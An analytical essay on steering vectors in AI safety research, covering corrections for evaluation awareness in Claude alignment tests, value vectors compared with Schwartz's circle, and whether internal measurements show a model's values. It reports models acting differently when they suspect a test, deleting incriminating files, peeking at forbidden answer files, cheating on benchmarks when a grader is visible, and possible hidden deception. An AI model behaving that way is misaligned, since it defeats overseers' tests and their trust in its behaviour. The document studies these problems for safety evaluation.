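A model may become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a later comparison by the Institute. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model did not have while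 working.

Souly and colleagues also separate cues in the task from cues in the environment. They took real coding sessions by the Institute's staff and ran the same tasks in their simulation. When models were shown a real session and a simulated one, they identified the test only slightly more often than chance, and the best model was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests. A task that makes a model suspect it is being tested doesn't necessarily invalidate the result, since the same request might make it suspicious in real use. A fake-looking reply from a software tool is a bigger problem because real tools wouldn't produce it.

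### Reducing the suspicion

Researchers can try to reduce the model's evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is being tested) instead of making the test more realistic. They find a direction v that represents this awareness, subtract a multiple αv from the activations, and run the test again. If the model misbehaves at a rate r in the ordinary test and r′ with steering, they treat r′ as a better estimate of its rate of misbehaviour in use. The difference r′ − r is then the amount by which the original test understated that rate.

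Steering can correct an alignment test only if it removes the model's awareness of being tested without changing anything else that affects its behaviour. The test also has to resemble real use in other respects, since steering can't correct an unrepresentative choice of scenarios.

### What happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers tried 14 directions. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten features had become more active on alignment tests during training. The other four directions came from pairs of prompts, such as one that describes the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and one that describes it as having a conversation with a user.

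The researchers subtracted each direction at every token. They chose the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect without badly damaging the text, and excluded garbled replies.

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems likely to get away with it. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test on over 80% of the prompts and misbehaved on none. All 14 steering directions made it say this less often, and some also made it misbehave. The highest misbehavior rates were 8% to 9%, but most directions produced rates of either zero or 1% to 5%.

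The rise from 0% to 8% applies only to the most effective directions on this set of prompts. Eight cases in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and choosing the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. If every direction had a true rate of 5% and the results were independent, the highest would still reach 8% or more about 85% of the time.

The effect was smaller on other tests. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 always said it was being tested on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and it never misbehaved. Steering produced one or a few cases of sabotage. In a test about financial crimes, the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misbehaviour.

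As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen features. This reduced the statements about testing less than subtracting the chosen features did, and it produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that subtracting the chosen features did more than disturb the model. The control is less informative about the four directions from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't scale those directions to the same length. Steering with one of the four led the model to delete the incriminating files in the scenario about leaked techniques.

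Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. Sonnet 4 may have recognised some of the tests too, so the comparison may understate the newer model's advantage. A snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 saved earlier in training misbehaved more under steering than the final version did, and sometimes more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model's improvement during training came partly from recognising tests and partly from other changes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also stresses that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

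### The same practice in 2026

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four steering directions, all from contrasting prompts, and set the strength at a tenth of the average activation's length at the model's middle layer. The random controls also changed, and now came from pairs of ordinary sentences with a similar structure, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls match the steering vectors more closely than a random feature does, because both are made by subtracting one sentence's activations from another's.

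In automated audits, where another model acts out a scenario over many turns, the direction contrasting testing with conversation moderately increased misbehaviour and reduced statements about testing. The increase was largest for cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects on misbehaviour and on statements about testing. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes and flattery stayed near zero under every condition.

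Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increase. The first is that Opus 4.6 may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. The second is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be just as cautious in real use and the original score would need no correction. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be very difficult to test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

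Steering left some of the model's awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, it nearly eliminated statements about testing, but Anthropic still found unstated awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. That share may be inflated, because Anthropic sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the whole transcript if the oracle's answer for any one token suggested a test. If the oracle wrongly detected awareness on 2% of tokens, independently each time, about 64% of transcripts without any awareness would be counted.

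For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the steering tests on an earlier version of the model, using three directions. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with examples lacking that behaviour. Steering again modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly showed a larger rise in deception under such steering than earlier models had.

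The Mythos Preview card also compares tests with ordinary use, using a tool that summarises activations in words. About 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits showed evaluation awareness, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal coding sessions, the rate of awareness was about 0.3%. The tool therefore doesn't find awareness everywhere, although coding sessions also give the model less reason to suspect a test than many audits do. A difference-of-means vector for awareness agreed only weakly with the tool's readings.

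Later models have the same problem. Anthropic mentions "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, and in the card for Mythos 5 it reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always state.

### Whether the direction controls awareness

To test a correction for unstated awareness, researchers need a model whose awareness they can observe. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, without mentioning the test in words. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that behaves this way. Further training discouraged it from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

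They then compared steering with adding a sentence to the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the symbol. In every column, the system prompt also tells the model that it is an X100.

| Questions | No change | Prompt: evaluation | Prompt: not an evaluation | Prompt: deployment | Vector towards evaluation | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
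| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

The prompts generally changed how often the symbol appeared more than the vector did. The exception was telling the model it was in deployment, which had less effect than steering it towards deployment, perhaps because developers can also test a model that is already in use. Telling the model explicitly that the interaction was not an evaluation almost eliminated the symbol.

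That doesn't show that a prompt is the better correction, because the model may have treated the sentence as an instruction about when to use the symbol, and a suspicious model may not believe it. But on MMLU, steering towards deployment left the symbol on 90.6% of the answers. A researcher who reran this test with steering and saw no change therefore could not conclude that awareness hadn't affected the model's behaviour.

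The symbol is also an imperfect measure of the awareness that matters in honeypots. It appeared mostly alongside signs of an exam question and was slightly less common where the original Qwen model voiced suspicion about the intent behind a request. In scenarios where the model acts as an agent, the symbol rarely appeared, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

The vector steered the model's awareness but was useless for reading it. Projections along the vector just before the model began its reasoning predicted the symbol slightly worse than guessing, by the median over four sets of questions. The best activation oracle did a little better. About 63% of the time, it gave a higher score to an answer that would contain the symbol than to one that would not. This is a reason to be cautious about the oracle's readings of Opus 4.6, although the models and questions were different.

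*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap between reading and steering in six open-weight models. In every model, a difference-of-means direction at the best layer distinguished test questions from real users' messages. But projections onto this direction barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value and was mostly no better than a random direction's.

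Steering Qwen3-8B and two Olmo3 models towards evaluation made them mention tests more, with reported rises in the average score of 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way, as the correction requires, did not consistently lower the score, because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers already scored 0. The experiment also measured only what the models said about testing, so it doesn't show whether steering changes how safely they behave.

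A steering direction may miss some of the cues a model uses to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to say whether a prompt came from a test and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations pointed to artificial details or to formatting, such as multiple-choice options. In models with around 12 billion or more, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% cited the purpose of the prompt or a remembered benchmark. Even the larger models are small by current standards, and a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer.

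Singh and Chaudhary then tried to change the models' answers from "evaluation" to "deployment". Steering worked on 27% of prompts on average, rewriting the prompts to remove telltale features worked on 48%, and combining the two worked on about 71%. Steering worked better in the larger models. They didn't compare these methods with random vectors or irrelevant rewrites, so some answers may have changed only because the interventions disturbed the model. A changed answer also doesn't mean the model would behave differently in a test where nobody asks whether it is being evaluated.

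### Did steering reveal the behaviour or cause it?

If a model misbehaves only after researchers use steering to reduce its evaluation awareness, it may be behaving as it would in real use. Alternatively, the steering may have impaired its reasoning or weakened its concern about harm, producing behaviour that would never otherwise occur.

Anthropic steered both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with random vectors to test whether general damage to the model could explain the change in behaviour. This control can't show whether a vector meant to reduce awareness of a test also changes something else. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents awareness of a test and the second represents concern about harm. Subtracting (1, 1, 0) from the activation (2, 2, 0) leaves (1, 1, 0), which halves both. A control vector of the same length along the third entry changes neither, so it would cause no misbehaviour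 even if the first vector caused misbehaviour only by reducing concern about harm.

Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for Sonnet 4.5 but considers it less likely because its prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and its features don't seem to encode ethics. Labels are weak evidence, since steering vectors made for unrelated behaviours can overlap with the directions involved in refusal. For a stronger check, researchers could find a direction u for concern about harm, remove it from the steering vector as they would from an activation, and run the test again. In the example, u is (0, 1, 0) and the new vector is (1, 0, 0), which reduces only awareness. The check works only for directions that researchers know to remove.

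Researchers can also check whether steering damages abilities unrelated to the misbehaviour. On two sets of practical biology questions, steering didn't significantly change Opus 4.6's accuracy. Anthropic ran this test to see whether the model was hiding its knowledge, but the result also suggests that steering at this strength did little general damage. The test can't show whether the model was still concerned about harm under steering.

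Transcripts can also help. When steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files, it didn't discuss the decision, which Anthropic says is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. The model may have taken whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or its reasoning may have been impaired. In another scenario, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while stating that this violated policy. It clearly still recognised the rule, though steering might have made it give the rule less weight.

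Similar changes in a score can have different causes, so the score alone may not show why a model's behavior changed. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with a feature for unsafe code in a session where the model tended to search for login credentials. Subtracting the feature made the model search less because it did the task by ordinary means instead. Adding a moderate amount of the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often.

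Anthropic also checked for the same relationship without steering. It used 1,000 replies to the honeypots from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final model mentioned tests too often for the analysis. Among replies that did not mention a test, readings on four awareness features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they explained only a small share of the differences between replies.

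The most direct check is to steer a model when researchers already know how it behaves outside tests. Hua and colleagues built such a model in 2025. According to Donnelly and colleagues, it writes type hints, optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a function expects, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints, which shows that the method can recover hidden behaviour. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua links the project to the Sonnet 4.5 results and says that his group trained various models that act differently in tests. However, the doubt about Sonnet 4.5 involves overcoming a concern about harm, which this check doesn't test because type hints are harmless.

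As a further control, researchers could steer a model while it responds to real requests for harmful help that it does not regard as tests. If steering made it comply more often with these requests too, the vector would be weakening its caution in general rather than removing a bias specific to tests. This control would also help decide between Anthropic's two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result, but the steering experiments in that model's system card do not include it.

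Researchers could also compare steering with a more realistic test, which doesn't interfere with the model's activations. Every model Souly and colleagues tested mentioned evaluations less often in their simulation than in the standard version of the same testing tool, and Sonnet 4.5 still committed no sabotage. If steering and greater realism both raise the rate of some misbehaviour, damage from the vector becomes a much less likely explanation. If only steering raises it, either the vector is the cause or the realistic test still looks like a test to the model.

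## Whether steering vectors capture values or single behaviours

A steering vector for benevolence might make a model choose kinder answers on one set of test questions and change nothing else. It would then have changed one behaviour, whereas changing a value should have wider effects. People who care more about others' welfare also tend to care more about equality and less about power, and we expect them to act on these values as well as state them. Researchers have recently tested whether steering vectors reproduce such relations between values, and whether one vector changes both what a model says about itself and what it chooses.

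### Twenty values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as goals that guide people in many situations, and arranges them on a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, tend to be compatible, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The arrangement comes from questionnaires answered in dozens of countries.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) reason that if steering vectors capture values, the angles between them should match the angles on this circle. They use a version with 20 values, so each step round the circle is 18 degrees. The predicted similarity of two values is

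T = cos(k × 18°),

where k is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. Achievement is next to "power: dominance", so their predicted similarity is 0.95. It is five steps from "security: societal", which gives 0, and directly opposite "benevolence: dependability", which gives −1.

To make the vectors, Abootorabi and colleagues built a set of 26,428 items. Each has a question, an answer that expresses one value and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all the items come from arguments in political discussions, religious texts and newspaper editorials, which three people had labelled with the values they appeal to. A language model wrote the neutral answers, and 89 of the 100 checked by hand were valid.

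The researchers made a vector for each value from about 180 items and subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. This removes whatever the vectors have in common, such as the difference between human and machine writing. They then computed the cosine between the vectors for each of the 190 pairs of values, and the rank correlation between these cosines and the prediction.

### How well the angles match

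The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The base model has only learned to continue text, while the tuned version has had further training to follow instructions. The last column shows how much the share of the base model's answers that express the value increased with steering.

| Method | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned | Gain from steering, base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
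| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Rotation towards the difference of means | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Curved path through activation space | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Vector trained on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Approximation of one training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

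The last three methods train vectors directly to produce the right output. They steer the base model nearly as well as most of the others, but the angles between their vectors hardly match the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that such training can yield any direction that produces the right answer, which fits the earlier finding that very different vectors can have the same effect.

The contrast is less clear in Llama-3.1-8B because the output-trained vectors steered much less well than most of the activation-based ones. Their correlations were again near zero, but they gained only 6 to 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 to 19.9 for three of the activation-based methods. Only the curved-path method, which gained 6.6 points and had a correlation of 0.31, allows a comparison with the output-trained vectors at similar strength.

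Larger models matched the circle better. With contrastive activation addition, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B version. But the paper gives 0.50 for this method on Llama-3.1-8B in one comparison and 0.37 in another, so a difference of about 0.1 between two models may not mean much.

### What a correlation of 0.51 is worth

Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so the best result accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. Some of that is easy to achieve, because 11 of the 190 pairs are subdivisions of a single value, such as power over people and power over resources, and their vectors would probably be similar under almost any theory. On the other hand, people's answers only approximately form a circle, so the score that human data would get on the same measure is a fairer standard than 1.0.

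The reported p-value for this result, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance, is below 10⁻¹³. Abootorabi and colleagues used a standard test that treats the 190 pairs as separate observations, but the pairs all come from 20 vectors, so one unusual vector changes 19 similarities. A better test would shuffle the names of the 20 values thousands of times and count how often the shuffled circle fits as well as the real one. The correlation of 0.51 would probably pass this test. The correlation of 0.24 for contrastive activation addition in the tuned model is less certain to pass, although its reported p-value is only 0.001.

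A more serious problem is that the labels overlap. The study turned 9,324 arguments into 25,517 items, so a typical argument appears under two or three values. If people often label an argument with both "benevolence: caring" and "universalism: concern", the vectors for those values come partly from the same kind of text and will be similar even if nothing in the model resembles Schwartz's circle.

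Abootorabi and colleagues tested for this by favouring arguments with only one label. In Qwen, the correlation fell to 0.32 for contrastive activation addition and 0.31 for autoencoder features. The score for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop. Only about half of the new items had a single label, so the test reduced the overlap without removing it. Rewording the items or drawing a fresh sample made less difference, with both methods scoring between 0.44 and 0.46.

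### Effects on other values

A test of transfer, which looks at the model's choices instead of the angles, provides separate evidence. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value at a time and measured how accuracy changed on questions about each of the other 19. They then adjusted these changes for the fact that some vectors have stronger effects overall and some values are easier to improve. If R is the adjusted change for a pair, their main score is

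(1/380) Σ R cos(k × 18°),

where the sum runs over all 380 combinations of a steered value and a different tested value. The score is high when steering helps neighbouring values more than average and opposing values less.

Activation-based methods scored well on this measure, while output-trained vectors stayed near zero. A related check measures only whether the average transfer falls as the distance round the circle grows. On a scale where 1 is a perfect decline, activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and output-trained vectors scored 0.08 to 0.20. Because this check ranks only ten averages, chance could easily produce a 0.33. The gap was much wider in Llama, where activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and output-trained vectors scored below zero.

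Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering with these methods strengthens compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. The adjusted scores can't show suppression, because they subtract the average rise in accuracy. If steering towards power raises accuracy by 12 points on achievement and 4 points on benevolence, and the average rise is 8, benevolence gets an adjusted score of −4 even though the model chose the benevolent answer more often than before.

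Across seven methods and two models, the main transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the match to the circle and 0.78 with the gain on the steered value. With only 14 combinations, that difference is little reason to prefer the angles to an ordinary measure of steering success. Overlapping labels may also have contributed, since the test questions for neighbouring values come from the same pool of arguments.

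### A check with a different theory

To see whether the results depended on Schwartz's theory, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Moral Foundations Theory, using 1,200 items based on Reddit comments. This theory divides moral foundations into those that concern individuals (care and equality) and those that bind groups together (proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). It doesn't specify angles, so the researchers took the average cosine between foundations in the same category and subtracted the average between foundations in different categories.

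Contrastive activation addition gave a difference of 0.10 in both Qwen and Llama, while the output-trained vectors gave differences between −0.03 and 0.03. The pattern is the same as before, but this is a weak test. There are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a pair and a group of four, so the theory's division would have a one in 15 chance of fitting best at random.

### Knowing how values relate

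Even a perfect match with Schwartz's circle would not show which values a model holds, because the circle describes which values tend to go together and is the same whether a person cares most about power or benevolence. A model could represent these relationships without holding the values, just as a novelist can understand that ambitious people often neglect their friends without being ambitious herself.

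The better fit in base models is easier to explain as knowledge about values than as values the models hold. A base model will continue either a tyrant's speech or a nurse's diary. Knowing which attitudes usually occur together helps it predict both texts well, but it needn't share those attitudes. Developers use instruction tuning to try to give a model the dispositions they want, yet tuning made the match worse with every method. Perhaps it moves the model towards a few favoured values and distorts its representation of the rest. The lower correlation doesn't show that the tuned model holds its values less firmly.

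Models that make no choices can recover much of the same structure from the meaning of words. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, gave the 57 statements of a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory to embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that their meanings can be compared. The researchers then subtracted the average vector from each statement's vector. The resulting similarities between values explained 55% of the variation in the similarities calculated from people's answers. This figure isn't comparable with the 26% above, because Pellert and colleagues compared their results with human data, not an ideal circle.

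In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), models told to play people with particular values also gave questionnaire answers that formed the expected circle. The same model can play someone who cares about tradition and then someone who cares about novelty, so the circle cannot depend on the model holding either value.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared value vectors from replies with and without an instruction to express the value. The component shared by both kinds of vector showed the relations between values that Schwartz's theory predicts. The part specific to replies without an instruction, where one might hope to find the model's own values, contributed to more varied wording. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that related values had similar vectors, but so did some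 opposed values, such as security and self-direction. The paper interprets its results as showing that models have some understanding of human values but not a copy of the human value system.

To show that a model holds a value such as benevolence, Abootorabi and colleagues would need to study its choices without steering. The model would have to favour other people's welfare over competing goals in many kinds of dilemma, including ones that don't name the value. Readings along the benevolence vector would have to predict those choices, and removing that vector's direction would have to change them. To test the effects of steering, Han and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict. Similar dilemmas could test a model's unsteered preferences.

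### What a model says and what it chooses

If a model held a value, we might also expect its self-description to match its choices. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, describes the models' value profiles as superficially coherent and says the research challenges the assumption that values are stable across situations. But a questionnaire and a task use different prompts, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its choices might come from the wording.

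Kocielnik and colleagues addressed this question in their risk-taking study by testing the same vector on two questionnaires. One asked about personality without mentioning risk, and the other asked how likely the model would be to do 30 risky things. They scaled the steering strength by how much the model's activations normally vary along the vector, which makes strengths easier to compare across models.

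In one task, the model sees 32 face-down cards and is told how many carry a loss. Each safe card earns points, and a loss card ends the round with a penalty. The model states in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the other task, it states how many times it would pump a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the model loses all of it if the balloon bursts. The researchers recorded how much steering changed the probabilities of high and low answers.

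The nine methods fall into four families according to what the researchers used to make the vectors. The table gives the median effect of each family, in units of how much the effects of random vectors vary. Chance alone is unlikely to produce effects above about 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
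| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors derived from descriptions and profiles made the models describe themselves as bolder in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not make their choices reliably riskier in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Steering up to eight times as strongly did not change the overall pattern.

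The vectors made from the models' own choices had by far the largest effect on choices, but they don't capture a general taste for risk either. When Kocielnik and colleagues made a vector from the card game and tested it on the balloon game, or the reverse, only 7% of the effect remained.

Only vectors derived from task instructions changed both choices and self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that these vectors partly encoded a preference for large numbers, since taking more risk meant naming a higher number in both tasks. After they removed 12 directions for such cues, including quantities and task wording, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. This test may be too strict, because taking more risk in this game means choosing more cards. A task in which the risky option was a smaller number would separate a preference for risk from a preference for large numbers.

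Weak steering doesn't fully explain the gap between words and choices. When the researchers put the same texts in the prompt, the effects were typically 11 times as large, but descriptions of bold people still changed self-descriptions much more than choices. The evidence from the balloon task is weaker than that from the cards, because the models gave only about 4% of their probability to the answers the researchers scored. The balloon results therefore describe preferences among answers the models would rarely have given.

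### Combining two vectors

Kocielnik and colleagues then tried to make words and choices agree. They took a vector B that changes choices and a vector S that changes self-descriptions, both of length one, and steered with

(1 − β)B + βS,

rescaled to length one, with β between 0.3 and 0.7. Self-descriptions and choices moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers subtracted βS instead of adding it, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. A model could thus describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

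The combination therefore restored agreement, but only because the researchers steered self-descriptions and choices separately. If a single disposition had governed both, steering them in opposite directions should have been much harder. It was somewhat harder, as the reversed combination achieved its intended effect 14 percentage points less often than the aligned one, although Qwen showed no difference. It was also harder when the vector for choices slightly changed self-descriptions as well, which suggests a weak link between the two.

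People show a similar gap. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their behaviour in risk tasks correlated only weakly with those answers and from one task to another. A model that fails this test may therefore be no less consistent than a person. Risk-taking may also be an unusually hard case, and results might differ for honesty, where we expect what people say about themselves to match what they do more closely.

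To show that a model holds a value, Kocielnik and colleagues would have to find a single vector that changes both self-descriptions and choices, and that still works on tasks unlike the one used to make it. They would also need evidence from the unsteered model, such as a level of risk-taking that is consistent across tasks and falls when they remove the direction. The tasks would have to involve more than naming a number in advance, which is close to answering another questionnaire item. Having the model manage a budget over many steps, with real losses when it gambles, would better measure what it is disposed to do.

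## The argument from internal measurements to desired values

Suppose a developer has a steering vector for honesty. Adding it makes a model's replies more honest, and readings along it on unsteered replies match independent ratings. She would like to conclude that the model is honest in the way she intended. To get there she needs five premises:

1. The model has stable values encoded inside it.
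2. The direction or circuit she measured is the encoding of one of them.
3. That encoding governs the model's behaviour in situations nobody has tested.
4. Nothing she has not measured overrides it.
5. The value she found is the one she wanted.

If any of these five premises is false, the measurement does not support the conclusion. If she gave each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance of all five being true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%.

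### Does the model have stable values?

Some of the best evidence for broad dispositions comes from training that went wrong. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the trained model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on one narrow subject had changed the model's behaviour on an unrelated one, as one would expect if its behaviour on both depended on a shared disposition.

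A later case fits the premise less well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 on a version of Claude that it had trained on the worst tasks it could find. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on benchmarks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Anthropic could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

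One could reply that Hacker Opus does have a stable disposition to do whatever earns a good grade when a grade is available. This supports a weaker version of the premise, in which a disposition holds only within some range of situations. But a developer who had measured the model only in ordinary conversations would have had no reason to suspect that the disposition they observed would stop holding when a grader was visible.

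### Is the measured direction the encoding?

OpenAI's study also supports the second premise. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find "misaligned persona" features that became more active in the badly trained models. Steering towards one of these features increased the misbehaviour, and steering away from it reduced it. The activation measurements and the steering results agree, which is better evidence than either alone.

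Steering a model's behaviour with a vector doesn't single out one direction, since very different vectors can have the same effect. Autoencoders don't single one out either. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results.

The method used to estimate a direction matters too. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained an image classifier to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land, so the classifier could succeed using only the background. To prevent this, they penalised it whenever a direction for the background influenced its answer. Its accuracy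 on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background was about 90% when they estimated that direction with a difference of means and about 80% when they used the direction a probe had learned.

A good detector is enough for a developer who only wants to flag dishonest replies, but the argument about values requires a direction that the model's choices depend on.

### Does it govern untested situations?

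Fel and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence for the third premise. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in which it combined given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file that the model was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of peeking at the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted from the reward a measure of the model's internal activity along a direction for cheating, peeking almost disappeared.

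The researchers then gave the models chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess. The model with ordinary training looked at the file 99% of the time, the original model 30%, and the penalised models at most 0.4%. One of the directions came from examples of cheating on software tasks, so both the measure and the behaviour had carried over to a new kind of task.

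However, both puzzles contain the same temptation, a file with the answer. Hacker Opus behaved very differently depending on whether it could see a grader, and a developer can't list in advance every feature of a situation that might have a similar effect. She can choose new situations that differ as much as possible from the old ones, and use her internal readings to predict the model's behaviour before she sees it. Successful predictions would make the premise more likely, but they wouldn't show what the model does in situations unlike any of these, which is the problem of θ and θ′ from the first section.

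### Does anything unmeasured override it?

A model could have an accurate encoding of honesty that controls nearly all its replies and still have a mechanism that makes it lie when lying would prevent its replacement. To establish the fourth premise, the developer has to show that no such mechanism exists.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that nobody is likely to show with high reliability that a model is not deceptive. Finding a circuit for deception is evidence that it exists, but a researcher who finds none may have missed it, because autoencoders and similar tools make errors and leave things out. Nanda asks whether she would have to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%, and she has no ground truth for measuring how much she has understood so far. Models seem to contain some tidy mechanisms and a long tail of messy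 rules of thumb. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but he isn't sure.

One reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. This would work only if explanations were nearly that complete, and another participant in the discussion estimated that the best existing ones cover 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. Nanda added that an autoencoder's copy of an activation can carry information that its labels don't describe, for example in the exact sizes of its numbers, so the "understood" part might still contain the deception.

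Nanda criticises people who demand near certainty from outward tests but recommend interpretability without holding it to the same standard. He used to argue this way himself. He does not conclude that outward tests are better, since a model may recognise a test or obey only because obeying helps it later.

He recommends using both, as layers of defence. Suppose an outward test and an internal measurement each miss 30% of deceptive models. If their misses are independent, only 9% of deceptive models will get past both, but if they miss the same models, the figure stays at 30%. The benefit of layering therefore depends on the methods failing for different reasons.

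Internal measurements sometimes reveal what a model's words do not. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into English during its tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed signs of the model recognising the test more than 5% of the time, but in most of these evaluations the model almost never said so. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, by contrast, a probe detected cheating almost perfectly but was of little use, because the model cheated by copying a value from the prompt, which was obvious from its answer.

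### Is it the value she wanted?

The fifth premise is partly a factual claim. A developer can write down what she means by honesty, for example that the model should volunteer bad news, and check whether the measured disposition includes doing so. But she can't use measurements to determine whether she has asked for the right thing.

In Fel and colleagues' mathematical model of training, for example, several inputs help predict the right answer, and one of them is "unwanted" only because people don't want it used. Similarly, an applicant's gender might help a program predict past hiring decisions. The reason to ignore it is a view about fairness, and measuring the program's activations can't show whether that view is right.

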